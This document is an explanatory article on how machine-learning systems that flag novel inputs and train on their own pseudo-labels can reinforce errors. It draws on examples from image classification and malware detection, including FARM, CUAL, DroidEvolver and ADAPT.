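# Feedback loops when AI systems learn from inputs they flagged as novel

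## What does it mean for a system to learn from what it flagged as novel?

Engineers train most machine-learning systems once, on labelled examples, then put them into service, where they sort new inputs into the classes they learned. A smaller group of systems keeps learning in service. Such a system flags inputs unlike anything in its training data, groups or labels them with little or no human help, and trains on the result. The updated model then handles the next inputs, so the system's output in one round becomes part of its training data in the next. Researchers call the wider field open-world learning, in which a deployed system detects unknown classes and learns to recognize them.

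In *FARM*, Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) built a classifier that sorts malicious Windows programs into families. They trained it on eight families, then tested it on 500 samples from each of eight other families. It flagged 84% of these samples as unfamiliar, but the rate varied by family. It flagged 499 of the 500 samples of the ransomware WannaCry, but only 98 of those from a family named Vobfus, and classified the other 402 as members of the training families. Vobfus often installs programs from two of the training families, and the model's internal representation placed its files close to theirs. When the researchers retrained the model without those two families, Vobfus formed a separate cluster.

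Flagged files go into a buffer, and a clustering algorithm runs on the buffer each time a file arrives. Once at least ten files form a coherent group, the system averages their internal representations into a "prototype" and adds it to the list of known families. Any later file close enough to the prototype counts as a member. When enough members have accumulated, the system retrains on them together with the original data. People may label a few examples at the start, since the researchers' few-shot method computes prototypes from a few labelled examples. But the later members are "not manually labeled" and enter the training set because the classifier assigned them to the new family.

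### The closed-world assumption and the four steps

An ordinary classifier spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes and returns the most likely one, so it cannot answer "none of these". This design relies on the closed-world assumption, which *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) defines as the premise that every class a system meets in deployment also appeared in training. This assumption often fails. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a self-driving car that meets a deer absent from its training classes, and a lung-disease model built before COVID-19. In both cases, a closed-world model may assign the new thing to an old class with high confidence.

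*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) first formally defined the alternative. At time t, the system has a set of known classes, Kₜ, and a reserved label, 0, for "unknown". A novelty detector decides which inputs are labelled 0. A labelling process then gives those inputs class names, and if it finds m new classes, they are added to Kₜ to form Kₜ₊₁. An incremental learning function extends the classifier to cover the new classes. A deployed system repeats this as a cycle of detecting novel inputs, grouping or labelling them, updating the classifier and redeploying it.

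Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, means deciding whether an input falls outside every class the system has learned. The simplest method flags the input as novel if the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold. Other methods use the model's feature space, where each input is represented as a list of numbers, and measure how far the input lies from the known classes.

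Rejected inputs then need labels. A person can provide them, or the system can cluster the inputs and treat each cluster as a class. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an input and the system then treats as correct. Self-training is training a model on its own pseudo-labels.

Systems usually learn from flagged inputs through continual learning, in which a model changes in steps as new data arrive, because retraining from scratch on everything takes too much computation. A persistent problem with this approach is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data. This happens because the same parameters serve old and new classes, so adjusting them for the new classes can make the model worse at the old ones. A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old classes into each update. The updated model then returns to service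 with a longer list of known classes, which changes what it flags as novel in the next cycle.

These steps depend closely on one another. Kim and colleagues consider a system that learns classes in successive batches and must later classify an input from any of them. They split the problem into finding the batch the input belongs to and finding the right class within that batch. Finding the batch is a form of novelty detection, because each batch's model must reject inputs from all the others. They prove that good performance on both parts is necessary and sufficient for good performance overall. A weak detector therefore limits the classifier even on classes it has already learned.

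### A complete pipeline: COUQ and CUAL

A group at Intel published two closely related versions of the whole cycle. *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning* (Rios, Sydir and colleagues, 2024) describes COUQ, a method for scoring how likely an input is to be new. *CUAL* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024) uses the same score to decide which inputs people should label and which the system should label itself.

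Both start from an image network that was pretrained on other data and stays frozen. It turns each image into a feature vector u, and only the components on top of it learn. Each round brings an unlabelled batch with two images of old classes for every image of a new class. The system has not seen these particular old-class images before, so it cannot simply recognise them.

The basic measurement is the feature reconstruction error, or FRE. For every class m the system runs principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which members of that class vary most. It compresses u onto those directions with a transform Tₘ, expands the result back to full size with the inverse transform Tₘ⁺, and measures what the round trip lost:

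FREₘ(u) = ‖u − Tₘ⁺(Tₘ(u))‖

An input from class m loses little information because the retained directions fit it well, while an input from outside the class loses a lot, so the error works as a distance from the class. Each class has its own transform, so adding a new class leaves the others unchanged, and this part of the system does not suffer catastrophic forgetting.

On the first pass through a batch, there are no new classes to compare with, so the score is the distance to the nearest old class. Inputs with high scores are probably new. The system then has to sort them into provisional classes, and the two papers describe two ways to do this. COUQ can run K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, without human involvement. Alternatively, people label a few of the inputs, and a small classifier trained on those labels handles the rest. Rios and colleagues call either component a novelty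 mapper. The system then computes a first, rough transform for each provisional class.

From the second pass on, the novelty mapper proposes a new class m for every input it scores, including inputs that in fact belong to old classes. The score becomes a ratio, with j running over the old classes:

S(u) = minⱼ FREⱼ(u) / FREₘ(u)

The ratio divides an input's distance from the nearest old class by its distance from the proposed new one. The table shows how this ratio sorts inputs, using invented distances and an assumed cut-off near 1.

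| Distance from nearest old class | Distance from proposed new class | Ratio | Sorting | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | Confidently new | Candidate for a pseudo-label |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | Confidently old | Set aside |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Ambiguous | Candidate for human labelling |

CUAL sets its cut-off two standard deviations above the average score of a validation set. It gives the top 20% of inputs above the cut-off the proposed class as a pseudo-label. People label the inputs closest to the cut-off, on either side, until the labelling budget runs out; in most of the experiments that budget was 0.5% or 1.25% of the data. The system then refits the transforms and the novelty mapper on everything labelled so far, rescores the batch and repeats until no input remains above the cut-off.

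At the end of the round, CUAL updates its long-term classifier. Stored examples of old classes get half the weight in the training objective, and human-labelled and pseudo-labelled new examples get a quarter each. In later rounds, the system treats the new classes as old.

### Where the model's judgement enters its training data

The model's output affects its later training in three places, and the first is the choice of which inputs to keep. If the detector mistakes a novel input for a known class, the input never reaches the buffer, so the system cannot discover a new class from it and no one is asked to label it. This happened to the 402 Vobfus samples. False alarms, conversely, put members of known classes into the material for new ones. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) adds a further filter,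 a "novelty manager", which checks the quality of each cluster and accepts it, returns it to the buffer or discards it. This can keep poor clusters out of training, but the novelty manager is still part of the system. It applies a quality measure that its designers chose, and it receives only what the detector passes on.

Feedback can also enter through labels. In CUAL, the component that proposes new classes learned from earlier human labels and pseudo-labels, and the transform in the denominator of the ratio is fitted to the same data. If CUAL mistakenly puts some old-class images in a provisional new class on one pass, the refitted transform will reconstruct similar images better, which lowers the denominator and raises their scores on the next pass. Human labels on ambiguous inputs can interrupt this loop, but misclassified images that score as confidently new don't receive human labels.

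A cluster also doesn't indicate what people would want to call it. Kim and colleagues point out that whether to label an animal "dog" or by its breed depends on the application. They conclude that a system generally cannot get labels for new classes or verify its detections without human involvement, and that any detection error will carry over into what the system learns.

What later counts as known is the least visible of the three. Once CUAL has absorbed a class, that class joins the old ones in the numerator of the score, so future inputs near it look familiar. Past detections also shift the cut-off, because the validation set used to choose it includes inputs that the system predicted to be novel in earlier rounds and held out from training. Similarly, the malware classifier recomputes every family's centre and distance threshold after a full retraining. A spurious class therefore does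 harm beyond its own members, because it changes which later inputs the system flags.

### How this differs from training on machine-generated data

A better-known feedback loop arises when developers train generative models on text or images that earlier models produced. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the result, model collapse, as a decline in performance when each generation trains on more synthetic data. Common patterns become over-represented and rare ones fade. The paper distinguishes model collapse from catastrophic forgetting, where new tasks interfere with old ones, and from poisoning, where an attacker plants data to change what a system learns.

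In the loop that begins with novelty detection, the model selects and labels real inputs, such as images from a camera or malware that someone wrote. If a generator stops producing rare cases, they disappear from the next training set. A deployed classifier keeps receiving rare inputs from the world and loses them only by overlooking or mislabeling them.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) treats the two loops together, modelling how a model's past outputs influence future training data, including when those outputs replace human annotations. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study the annotation route alone. They used a real dataset of 71 observations, each with 4,088 gene-expression measurements, and had each generation of a model label the data for the next. The measurements stayed real throughout, but the labels agreed less and less with the true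 ones, and three standard methods for selecting relevant genes drifted away from the genes they had selected under correct labels. Real inputs therefore do not always prevent this kind of decay. The experiment is harsher than the systems above in one respect, because its basic version replaces all the labels in every generation, while CUAL and the malware classifier keep some of the original labelled data in training. It also involves no novelty detection or new classes.

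### From the expert to the pseudo-label

Early open-world research avoided most of these problems by assuming that humans would label whatever the system flagged. Bendale and Boult made this assumption, though they wrote that ideally all the steps would run automatically. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) noted the same assumption. Experiments usually replace the human expert with an oracle, an assumed source of perfect labels. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) relies on an oracle to label the objects of interest among the unknowns, and *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) still does.

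Rios and colleagues object to a second, less obvious use of the oracle. Many continual-learning experiments assume that each unlabelled batch contains only new classes, as if someone had already removed all the familiar inputs. Under that assumption a system cannot confuse new with old, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform in deployment, where the two arrive mixed. An oracle is still useful as an upper bound. With every label supplied, the CUAL classifier averaged 92.4% accuracy on one image collection, compared with 86.6% for CUAL itself.

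The pressure to do without the expert comes largely from the number of flagged inputs. Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) note in *Continual Novelty Detection* that in many settings these inputs have no labels. In malware analysis, a human analyst can review about 80 samples a day, according to Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) in *SEED*, while Guldemir and colleagues cite an industry figure of more than 300,000 Windows malware detections a day. At that rate, reviewing them all would take about 3,750 analysts.

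A system called "autonomous" may learn without engineers but still rely on others for labels, or it may generate the labels itself. *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns in service without human engineers but asks human co-workers or other agents to name each new object. Jafarzadeh and colleagues formalise open-world learning without labels, in which pseudo-labels from clusters replace human ones. Amalapuram and colleagues cite two security tools that also replace human labels: INSOMNIA, which labels new network traffic automatically, and DroidEvolver, which generates pseudo-labels for new malware variants. They warn that such self-labelling can contaminate what the model learns, an effect they call "self poisoning".

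## How does a wrong label reinforce itself?

Some security researchers use the term self-poisoning for what the rest of machine learning calls confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, trace it to training on incorrect predictions, after which the model is more confident in those predictions and tends to "resist new changes". *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as arising when wrong pseudo-labels reinforce a model's prediction errors.

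### From a wrong prediction to a confident one

Suppose a classifier that knows only cats and dogs receives a photograph of a fox and gives "dog" a probability of 0.96. Most self-training methods accept a pseudo-label only if the model's highest class probability exceeds a threshold t. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, give the value 0.95 for FixMatch, a widely used method, so the fox would pass. They write the training loss for an unlabelled input x as

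L(x) = −1[max p(x) > t] · log p_ŷ(x)

Here ŷ is the class to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the bracket equals 1 if the input passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. For the fox, the loss is −log 0.96, or about 0.04. The formula uses ŷ instead of the animal's true class, so training can reduce this loss only by pushing the probability of "dog" closer to 1.

The same parameters process every image, so this update also tends to raise the probability of "dog" for other foxes. A fox image that scored 0.93 before may now score 0.96, pass the unchanged threshold and become another mislabeled training example.

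The simplest example is a linear classifier. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, point out that a model scores perfectly on labels it has just produced. If nothing limits the size of its weights, multiplying them all by a large number lowers the loss further, because it moves every output further from zero. The decision boundary stays where it was, so no prediction changes, but the model becomes more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones.

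Arazo and colleagues measured this in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After each pass through the data, they calculated how far the network's output for the images it had misclassified was from an even spread over the ten classes. This distance, a measure of the network's certainty, rose sharply during training. Part of the rise may come from a term in their training objective that rewards concentrated probabilities. However, putting a minimum number of labelled images in every batch and training on blends of two images and their labels reduced the rise even with that term in place.

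The first of these works because true labels are otherwise rare. With 500 labelled images in the collection and batches of 100, an average batch contains one image with a true label and 99 with labels the model assigned.

Errors early in training matter most. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a small network for 200 iterations on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. After the first 25 iterations, training corrected the remaining wrong pseudo-labels only slightly. Supplying better pseudo-labels for a short period helped more at the start of training than later. The number of true labels also had a threshold-like effect. Runs with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class ended with almost equally accurate pseudo-labels, while runs with two ended with clearly less accurate ones. A newly discovered class is in the worst position on both counts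 because training on it has just begun and it may have no human labels.

### What a confidence threshold can stop

Thresholds remove many errors. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), pseudo-labels accepted at a threshold of 0.95 were substantially more accurate than the rejected predictions. But the accepted images were mostly easy, distinctive ones rather than ambiguous scenes of mixed cloud, so they added little new information to the model's training.

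*MTSSL* (2026) proves for a simple logistic model that raising the threshold reduces the number of correct pseudo-labels as well as wrong ones. Later methods adjust the threshold for each class or as training proceeds, but they still compute it from the model's own probabilities. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes the practice as empirically successful but justified only heuristically.

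Another filter for language models is to sample several answers to a question and use the most common one as the pseudo-label. *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of samples, provided the correct answer is already the model's most likely one. But voting, like thresholding, tests whether the model is consistent with itself. By the same reasoning, if a wrong answer is the most likely one, more samples make a wrong majority more likely.

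### Why novel inputs are the hard case

A confidence threshold is useful only if confident predictions are more often right. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, tested this on wildlife photographs with the species arranged in a tree. An image of an unknown species should receive the label of the closest group above it, such as its genus. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the model assigned an image to a known species, but confidence and accuracy were unrelated when it treated the species as new and assigned the image to a higher group.

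Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns the features that separate its known classes, and its training does not push it to learn any others. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network's internal representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A detector based on distance in that feature space scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dogs and cats are not difficult to tell apart, but the training had not required the network to do so.

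Li and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which a detector flags images from the training distribution as novel. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. A detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of novelty will flag these photographs.

Training worsens a model's tendency to assign new inputs to old classes. Wallin and colleagues recorded when each image first received each label. Correct labels came early, followed by a wave of wrong and overly specific ones as the model assigned unfamiliar species to known groups that looked similar. They then refused new labels for a group once its first wave had passed, and the labels given to unknown species stayed accurate throughout training. *Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Uncurated Unlabeled Data for Remote Sensing Images*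 (2023) describes the same process in aerial images. A detector trained to find vehicles labels some ships and harbours as vehicles confidently enough to pass the threshold, and the problem grows over several rounds of training.

Detectors are usually compared at a setting that accepts 95% of known inputs, which means that they wrongly flag 5%. At that setting, Li and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors missed over 60% of new-class images on average across 14 models. The result depends heavily on the data:

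- In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a deliberately difficult benchmark, the best combination of model and detector still missed 64.4%. One strong model missed 65.0% there but averaged 21.2% on other datasets.
- In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), one detector missed 8.9% of the images in a test collection when the known classes were pets, and 99.8% of the same collection when they were satellite views.

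*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two detection methods improved as the underlying image model grew. Li and colleagues agree that larger models help, but even the largest model they tested represented some new images so much like known ones that no detector using its features could separate them.

### A base-rate example

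Even a much better detector can produce a poor training set if new inputs are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged as new | Accepted as known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Known inputs | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Of the 925 flagged inputs, 475 are not new, so 51% of the material for new classes comes from old ones. In general, if a share π of inputs is new, and the detector catches a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

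false share of flags = (1 − π)f / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Security researchers call this the base-rate fallacy, after a paper on intrusion detection that Stefan Axelsson published in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his medical example, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test detects every case, only about one positive result in a hundred is correct. The 2022 paper also describes a detector for malicious commands that, for the same reason, raised far more false alarms than its developers expected.

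The share of flags that are false depends as much on how many inputs are new as on the detector. The Intel experiments described earlier used two old-class images for every new one. At that ratio, 10% of the example detector's flags would be false. If only 1% of inputs were new, 85% of its flags would be false. A test stream rich in new classes can therefore make a system look much safer than it would be in a deployment where new classes seldom appear.

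The example's detection rate is also optimistic. If the detector missed 60% of new inputs, roughly the average that Li and colleagues found, it would catch 200 instead of 450, and 70% of the flags would be false. With 90% detection but a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 17% of the flags would be false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts the false-alarm rate of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. But attacks are usually far rarer than one input in twenty, which raises the share of flags that are false.

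The 475 false flags are unlikely to be a random sample of the known inputs, because unusual or ambiguous members of a class tend to be flagged more often. They may also resemble one another enough to form a cluster. Training on them as a new class teaches the model to assign some members of an old class to the new one. The 50 missed inputs remain in old classes, and a reviewer who checks only flagged inputs would never find them. If the system also trains on its confident predictions for known classes, these 50 can widen the old classes and make later members of the new class harder to detect.

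### How errors add up over rounds

A simple recursion, offered as an illustration and not fitted to any experiment, shows what repetition does. Let eₜ be the share of wrong labels in round t:

eₜ₊₁ = a + g · eₜ

The constant a is the share of errors that would arise in each round even if all earlier labels had been correct. The feedback factor g measures how strongly existing errors carry over. At g = 0.5, every two percentage points of error in one round add one percentage point in the next. If g is below 1, the error share approaches a / (1 − g). If g is 1 or more, the error share grows until it reaches a ceiling, here set at 100%. The table assumes a = 0.05 and no errors before the first round.

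| Feedback factor g | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 9.5% | 20% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 11% | 37% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four systems start with the same error share, and after two rounds the best and worst differ by only 3.5 percentage points. A short trial could easily miss the difference between a system that settles at 10% and one that fails completely. Based on the table, when feedback is strong, reducing it slightly seems to help as much as a large cut in fresh errors. At g = 0.9, reducing g to 0.8 lowers the long-run share from 50% to 25%, and so does halving the fresh errors.

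In real systems, g may not be constant. A few errors may disappear in training if they are scattered among many correct labels, but may spread if they are concentrated in one class. Self-training theory addresses this difference.

### When self-training corrects errors

Kumar and colleagues studied a classifier that starts with labelled data and then meets a series of unlabelled datasets, each slightly different from the last. At each step, the current classifier labels the new data and a new classifier is trained on those labels, with no true labels added after the start. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), which improves the analysis of this procedure, expresses each step as minimising disagreement with the previous classifier's labels.

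Their main result concerns linear classifiers for two classes and relies on four conditions about the data:

- Some classifier of limited weight size R separates the classes well at every step, with a loss of at most α*.
- Between steps, no input in either class has to move further than a distance ρ, which is smaller than the margin 1/R that training tries to keep between the inputs and the decision boundary.
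- The proportions of the two classes stay the same.
- The inputs are not too large on average.

Under these conditions, if the old classifier has loss L_old on the old data, the retrained classifier's loss on the new data satisfies, with high probability,

L_new ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] · L_old + α* + a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n

where n is the number of unlabelled inputs. An input that lies safely on the correct side of the boundary stays on that side after a small move, so the old classifier still labels it correctly. Training on mostly correct labels then restores the margin before the next move.

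The factor multiplying the old loss is at least 2. If we use it as g in the recursion, errors can grow exponentially, and Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which they do, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The guarantee is still useful, because a classifier that never adapts can get every input wrong after two such shifts. If the data don't change, the loss grows at most linearly with the number of rounds. Under stricter assumptions, where each class is a round Gaussian cloud and the starting classifier is close to the best one, self-training on unlimited data recovers the best classifier at every step.

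Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, identify conditions under which training reduces the error. They call two inputs neighbours if small changes, such as cropping or slightly altering an image, can make them overlap. Their "expansion" assumption says that any small group of inputs within a class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the group. A separation assumption says that such changes move at most a small share μ of inputs from one true class into another. The initial classifier must also mislabel less than a third of every class, and c must exceed 3. The error bound uses either c or one divided by the largest share mislabelled in any class, whichever is smaller.

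The new classifier has to fit the pseudo-labels while giving neighbouring inputs the same label. Its error then satisfies

Err_new ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] · Err_old + [2c / (c − 1)] · μ

If a small patch of images is mislabelled, expansion implies that its correctly labelled neighbours outweigh it by at least c − 1 to 1. A classifier cannot fit both sets of labels without breaking consistency, so the best solution is to give the patch its neighbours' label. The bound has the same form as the recursion, with g equal to 2/(c − 1), which is below 1 whenever c exceeds 3. With c = 5 and negligible μ, one round at least halves the error.

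This guarantee applies to self-training only when the training enforces consistency between neighbours. Expansion is a property of the whole population of possible inputs, so no finite dataset can confirm it. Wei and colleagues therefore illustrated it with images from a generative model. Other guarantees have similar limits. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a result in which a linear classifier reaches the correct solution with fewer labelled examples, given suitable assumptions about its starting point and the amount of unlabelled data.

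### What an entirely new class does to these guarantees

A new class breaks the conditions for gradual change. Its share of the data jumps from zero, so the class proportions don't stay constant, and it has no earlier version from which its members could have moved a short distance. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar situation with handwritten digits. When the digits rotated slowly from upright to about 60 degrees, gradual self-training reached 88% accuracy on the rotated ones. When the researchers instead mixed in a growing proportion of fully rotated digits, accuracy was 33.5%, hardly better than the 33.0% from adapting to those digits directly. The mixture changed gradually, but each rotated digit was far from anything the classifier had learned, which is also how new classes usually arrive.

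Some systems avoid part of the problem because their labels are broad. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) found that two collections of Android programs drifted progressively further from the training data over a year, and built on the gradual-shift theory to update malware detectors. Their main task has two labels, malicious and harmless, so a new malware family still has a correct label, which it would not have if the system had to name the family.

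The expansion argument fails even more plainly while the new class has no label of its own. Every pseudo-label in that class is wrong, so the mislabelled share is 100%, far above the permitted third, and there are no correctly labelled neighbours to correct the errors. Enforcing consistency may then spread one wrong label across the whole class. A new class that closely resembles an old one can also violate separation, as may have happened with the Vobfus files that the malware classifier assigned to familiar families.

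Correction becomes possible again once the system creates a label for the new class. Suppose the 500 new inputs in the base-rate example form a single class, and the system gives the new label to everything it flags. It mislabels 10% of the new class and an average of 5% of the old ones. Both figures are below a third, so they meet the condition even though most of the flags are false. The condition depends on the share of each true class that is mislabelled, not on the share of flags that are correct.

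However, the correct neighbours must be in the training data. If the system trains only on flagged inputs, all 475 inputs from known classes carry the wrong label, and no nearby examples carry the right one. Replaying stored examples of old classes supplies some of the missing evidence. The errors must also be spread across classes. If all 475 false flags came from one class with 1,000 members, the system would mislabel 47.5% of it. And if the detector missed 60% of new inputs, 300 of the new class's 500 members would carry old labels. These would outnumber the correctly labelled members, so the theorem would not guarantee that further training would correct them.

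## Does training on its own labels improve a system or damage it?

Self-training has improved some systems and damaged others, sometimes with the same method. It tends to help when the starting model is fairly accurate, true labels stay in the training set and the data change slowly. When those conditions fail, the system can end up worse than one that never updates. The early evidence comes from fixed image collections. Malware detection is a harder test, because new programs arrive every month and attackers keep changing theirs.

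### Fixed image collections

Researchers usually test self-training by hiding most of the labels in a fully labelled collection. Arazo and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, leaving either 500 or 4,000 images labelled. They compared plain pseudo-labels with the two remedies mentioned earlier. The first, known as mixup, is training on blended images with matching labels, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. The second is putting at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100. The table gives the share of validation images that each version misclassified.

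| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Mixup and 16 true labels per batch | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Networks trained on the true labels alone misclassified 43.6% of the test images with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. The comparison is rough because these networks had some extra protection against overfitting and were tested on different images. Still, it suggests that plain pseudo-labels reduced accuracy with 500 labels and improved it with 4,000. A network that starts out wrong on almost half the images will give many of them wrong pseudo-labels and then train on those errors.

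More true labels per batch did not always help. When 64 of every 100 images in a batch had true labels, the error with 500 labels in total rose to 19.4%, probably because the network saw the same few images too often. The type of network also mattered. One design still misclassified 29.5% of images with both remedies. Adding further image distortions and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced its error to 10.9%.

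Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Self-Training Methods*, also found that self-training helped on one dataset and hurt on another. Their basic procedure raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.7% to 86.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 62.2%. Accuracy fell further, to 59.2%, when the pseudo-labels recorded only the most likely class instead of the full spread of probabilities. The researchers then continued training from the previous model instead of starting afresh, fixed the share of true labels in each batch, balanced the classes, and calibrated the model so that it would be right about 80% of the time when its confidence was 80%. With these changes and longer training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 69.8%.

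True labels can also correct the model that produces the pseudo-labels. In most self-training, a fixed "teacher" model labels images and a "student" model learns from those labels. In *Meta Pseudo Labels*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020) trained the two together. After each student update, they measured the student's loss on truly labelled images and used it to adjust the teacher towards labels that helped the student. The student reached 90.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. The feedback to the teacher depends on the truly labelled images, so it doesn't directly check pseudo-labels for a class missing from them.

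Most of these experiments also drew labelled and unlabelled images from the same classes. In one exception, by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, half of the 84,000 unlabelled images belonged to 100 unknown classes. Accuracy on the ten known classes still rose from 85.8% to 92.6%, and to 93.1% when a filter removed images that probably belonged to unknown classes. The unknown images did little damage, but the system did not have to learn the unknown classes.

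### DroidEvolver and its collapse

*DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an Android malware detector that updated itself without human labels after its initial training. Five linear classifiers voted on each app. When one began to disagree with the group, the system left it out of the vote and retrained it on the group's verdicts.

The researchers trained the detector on 6,286 apps from 2011 and had it classify 57,539 newer apps over the next five years. It achieved an F1 score of 95.3%, which fell by an average of only about 1% a year. F1 is high only if both precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, and recall, the share of malware the detector catches, are high.

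However, about half the apps in the dataset were malware, a far larger share than in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If half the apps are malware, its F1 is 95%. If a tenth are malware, the same detector's F1 is about 79%, because a larger share of the apps it flags are harmless.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined DroidEvolver in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (2021), after correcting biases of this kind. According to Alam and colleagues' paper on ADAPT, DroidEvolver's performance then dropped suddenly and severely through self-poisoning. A vote among its five classifiers can outweigh an error in one, but if most of them share an error, retraining spreads it to the rest. Kan and colleagues' improved version, DroidEvolver++, still deteriorated rapidly after a short period if it relied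 on pseudo-labels alone.

DroidEvolver++ uses linear classifiers that were weak even without self-training, so its low score alone does not show that self-training damaged it. In *MORPH*, Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) tested DroidEvolver++ on Android apps with its updates switched on and off. Its F1 averaged 23.3% with updates, 2.65 points lower than without them, so the frozen version must have averaged only about 26%. MORPH, their own self-training neural network, averaged 53.8% on the same task, about four points more than an identical network without updates.

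### Monthly updates with ADAPT

ADAPT can update several kinds of classifier. It begins with a model trained on human-labelled programs and repeats four steps each month:

1. The current model estimates the probability that each new program is malware.
2. The system accepts a pseudo-label if the probability passes a threshold for that class.
3. It adds the accepted programs to the original labelled data, along with altered copies and mixup blends.
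4. It retrains the model on the combined set.

The next month's training set starts again from the original labelled data, so old pseudo-labels do not accumulate in it. They still influence the model that assigns the next pseudo-labels.

The thresholds follow the model's average confidence in each class. If τ is the base threshold for a class and μ is the average confidence of that month's predictions for it, then

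τ_new = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

where λ sets how strongly the threshold responds. With invented values of τ = 0.70 and λ = 0.4, a fall in average confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 would lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.72. The system would then still accept some malware that looks less familiar than before.

Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT on two Android datasets, two Windows datasets and one PDF dataset. The table shows F1 scores for DroidEvolver++ and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

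| Dataset | Unchanged XGBoost | DroidEvolver++ | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

DroidEvolver++ scored below the unchanged model on all five. On PDF files, where an unchanged random forest scored 98.0, DroidEvolver++ missed almost no malware but flagged 19.3% of the harmless files. An adaptive random forest, another self-training method, missed 80% of the malware on the same data. Self-training errors can therefore push a detector towards either class.

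ADAPT improved XGBoost on every dataset. It closed about half the gap between the unchanged model and one retrained on true labels on Drebin, and about a third on APIGraph. On BODMAS and the PDF files, the unchanged model was already so accurate that the gain was less than one point. ADAPT made some other models slightly worse, including the random forest on BODMAS and the neural network on the PDF files. On EMBER, ADAPT beat retraining on true labels, probably because the retrained model was trained without altered copies or mixup.

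The improved Drebin detector was still poor, missing 56.6% of malware on average, compared with 65.6% for the unchanged one. Both figures are far above the one-third limit in the guarantee by Wei and colleagues, so self-training can evidently help even where that guarantee does not apply.

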